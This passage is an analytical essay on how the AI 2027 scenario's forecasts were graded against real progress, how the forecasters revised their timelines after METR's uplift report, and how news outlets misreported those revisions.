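Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025, such as AI agents that were impressive but unreliable, seemed to be on schedule.

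In *AI 2027*, takeoff runs from about January to December 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those figures by 0.65 would put takeoff 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In July the group raised its estimate to 75% as more data came in, and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. Without the allowance for slower growth, this range puts the start of takeoff between March and October 2027.

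Some of the increase may come from changes to the grading. In August the group dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these, SWE-bench, had been among the slowest measures. The group also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing power because there was too little data. The 65% and 70–90% figures are therefore not strictly comparable.

The group's largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which rose much less in its chosen survey than the scenario predicted. The forecasters wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. A reader objected that their impressions come disproportionately from people who already follow AI. One forecaster agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over those impressions, but added that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI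 improves. Leaving public attention out would have raised the estimated pace.

The scenario also has China concentrating its AI development in a single national effort by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between the two countries' models. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and the capabilities index suggested four months.

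### Behind the scenario but accelerating faster

AI-driven acceleration could be five months ahead of the scenario in November even if events were running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace in August. The pace is an average over the whole period since April 2025, while the acceleration describes how fast AI is progressing now.

Suppose a scenario predicts that AI will gain one point a month for 20 months, but AI actually gains 0.6 points a month for the first 15 months and 1.4 a month for the last five. It gains 16 points instead of 20, so its overall pace is 80% of the scenario's, even though it improved 40% faster than predicted in the last five months.

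A company could also get more help from AI than the scenario predicted and still be behind because it has fewer chips. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought, though they were very unsure, that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, a year-old model. METR's figure also covers one company, while the grading includes things like valuations and public opinion.

The grading probably also underestimated AI's help. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures with little connection to real-world capabilities, such as benchmark scores and data center construction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

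The uplift score was so low partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting point. Suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x in a year, and the forecasters later decide that it began at 1.05x and rose to 1.2x. The amount above 1 has quadrupled, but uplift has only just reached the level at which the scenario started. METR's report then gave the forecasters better evidence about the current level, so part of the apparent jump between August and November corrects an earlier underestimate.

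Later gradings can help test METR's figure. If AI at the leading companies really is improving faster than in the scenario, measured capabilities should start to catch up with the scenario during 2027. If they stay at 70–90% of the predicted pace, either the acceleration was smaller than METR estimated or it isn't reaching the models that outsiders can test.

### What good revision looks like

Forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next revise a forecast, because if they expect to be more confident next month, they already have a reason to be more confident today.

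For example, suppose someone gives a 50% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 and is waiting for a new report. They think there is a 60% chance that the report will raise their estimate to 70% and a 40% chance that it will lower their estimate to 20%. The weighted average is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20%, or 50%, so their current estimate is consistent. If the two possible estimates were 80% and 40% instead, with the same probabilities, the average would be 64%, and their current estimate should be 64%.

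This rule applies to the probability that something happens by a fixed date. A median can predictably drift later while the milestone doesn't arrive. For example, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 25% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and the rest to later years, which puts the median around May 2029. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the median moves eight months later, to the end of 2029, with no other news. This drift explains little of what happened in 2025, because few forecasters expected AGI to arrive that year.

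The rule also gives a rough way to tell overreaction from slowness. People who overreact tend to reverse themselves, while people who react too slowly tend to make several changes in the same direction.

Kokotajlo's record looks more like slow updating. Since 2018, his median AGI forecast has moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times, according to the AI Futures Project's list and the three updates of 2026. The direction reversed only twice in ten opportunities. If each move were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer reversals would occur only about 5% of the time. Lifland's forecast moved earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier three times.

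This is weak evidence, since it uses medians and some of the moves are small. If two pairs of Kokotajlo's closely spaced moves are each counted as one move, the 5% rises to about 14%. The two forecasters also work together, so their records aren't independent.

### Did forecasters overreact to METR's report?

In a November essay subtitled "people are updating too quickly", Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Mowshowitz thinks the changes are in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks many of them are making up for changes they should have made months ago.

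The AI Futures Project's model had given a very low probability to an acceleration as large as METR's figure implies, so the size of the project's revision doesn't show that it overreacted. The forecasters could still have trusted that figure too much, and their past record isn't enough to tell whether they did. If they did, their next revision should tend to be toward later dates.

Mowshowitz's complaint about late changes has better support. In August, Kokotajlo assumed slower growth in uplift than Anthropic's staff surveys implied, partly out of deference to colleagues. Similarly, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, saw little reason to change his forecast after two models beat his expectations, and then the next model beat them again. A second surprise in the same direction suggests that the first deserved more weight.

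Both of Mowshowitz's criticisms can be true of the same person. Someone who ignores months of evidence and then reacts to one alarming report can move from a forecast that is too late to one that is too early.

The AI Futures Project's longer record doesn't support the charge of asymmetry. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI later by more than three years, and Lifland moved his later by about three. The group subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Other forecasters' moves in the same direction aren't a sign of bias either, because they were all reacting to much the same news. For the same reason, their agreement shouldn't count as several independent pieces of evidence.

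Tadepalli's charge may still be a fair description of November. He cites contrary evidence, including Google DeepMind's recovery and Anthropic's probable use of extra research compute. A forecaster who shifted a forecast by two years because of METR's report should be willing to shift it back if such evidence accumulates.

### How "delayed" doom made headlines

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner carried the Guardian's version under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the article, his group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027" and had set 2034 as the date for superintelligence.

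The comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. The earlier date, 2027, was the most likely year, while the new dates came from the model with every setting at its median value. Those settings were Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's, and the group's website showed them by default, with a note explaining this.

A fair comparison gives a delay of two to three years, whereas the article implied around five. Lifland's median for full coding automation went from 2030 to 2032, and Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030.

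A careful reader could spot the problem from the article itself. It called 2027 a "most likely" guess and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication. It also reported that the new forecast gives no date for the destruction of humanity, although the headline said the expert had delayed that date.

Other outlets made the error worse or added to the confusion. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the group had predicted that autonomous coding would "likely occur by 2027". The group had given 2027 as the most likely year, but eWeek's wording implies a probability above 50%. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 2030 as the new date for the "doomer scenario", and The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030". Coverage of one update included 2030, the early 2030s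 and 2034 because the dates were for different milestones and came from different forecasters.

In its correction, the AI Futures Project named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and objected that some of them implied the group had once been confident about 2027. But it admitted that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years, which made them hard to compare correctly. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. A reader suggested that the group also use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, so that a word like "likely" always means the same thing.

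### What happened to the no-slowdown condition

In November, Lifland and colleagues titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The title omits this condition and replaces the SAR with an intelligence explosion, which might not follow within the year. "After All" also suggests that the group had originally predicted 2027, a misreading it had corrected in January.

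Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), an article for Defense One, appeared nine days later. The table compares its headline with other accounts of the forecasts.

| Source | Claim about the date | Treatment of a slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, title | An intelligence explosion in 2027 | Not mentioned |
| Lifland and colleagues, summary | A SAR probably in 2027 | States the condition |
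| Croxton, headline | Superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" | Not mentioned |
| Tadepalli, summary of the forecast | The group predicts "superintelligence in 2027" | Not mentioned |
| Mowshowitz | A SAR in 2027 slightly less likely than not | Adds that a slowdown would make timelines longer |
| Irish Examiner, January 2026 | Superintelligence in 2034 | Calls the original scenario one of "unchecked" development, but puts no condition on the new date |

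Croxton's headline is accurate even without the condition, because saying that something "may" happen next year allows for it being prevented. Tadepalli's summary changes the meaning more, because it turns a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI into a prediction of superintelligence, although some of the forecasters may think it less likely than not. The January articles are harder to fault for leaving out the condition, since the group had not yet decided whether its dates assumed no slowdown.

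Leaving out the condition that no government enforces a slowdown changes the 2027 forecast much less than turning a probability into a flat prediction or a SAR into superintelligence, because governments seem unlikely to enforce one so soon. The omission has more effect on what readers think they can do. Lifland and colleagues published the forecast partly to argue for a pause, but someone who sees only the title could easily conclude that it is too late for one.
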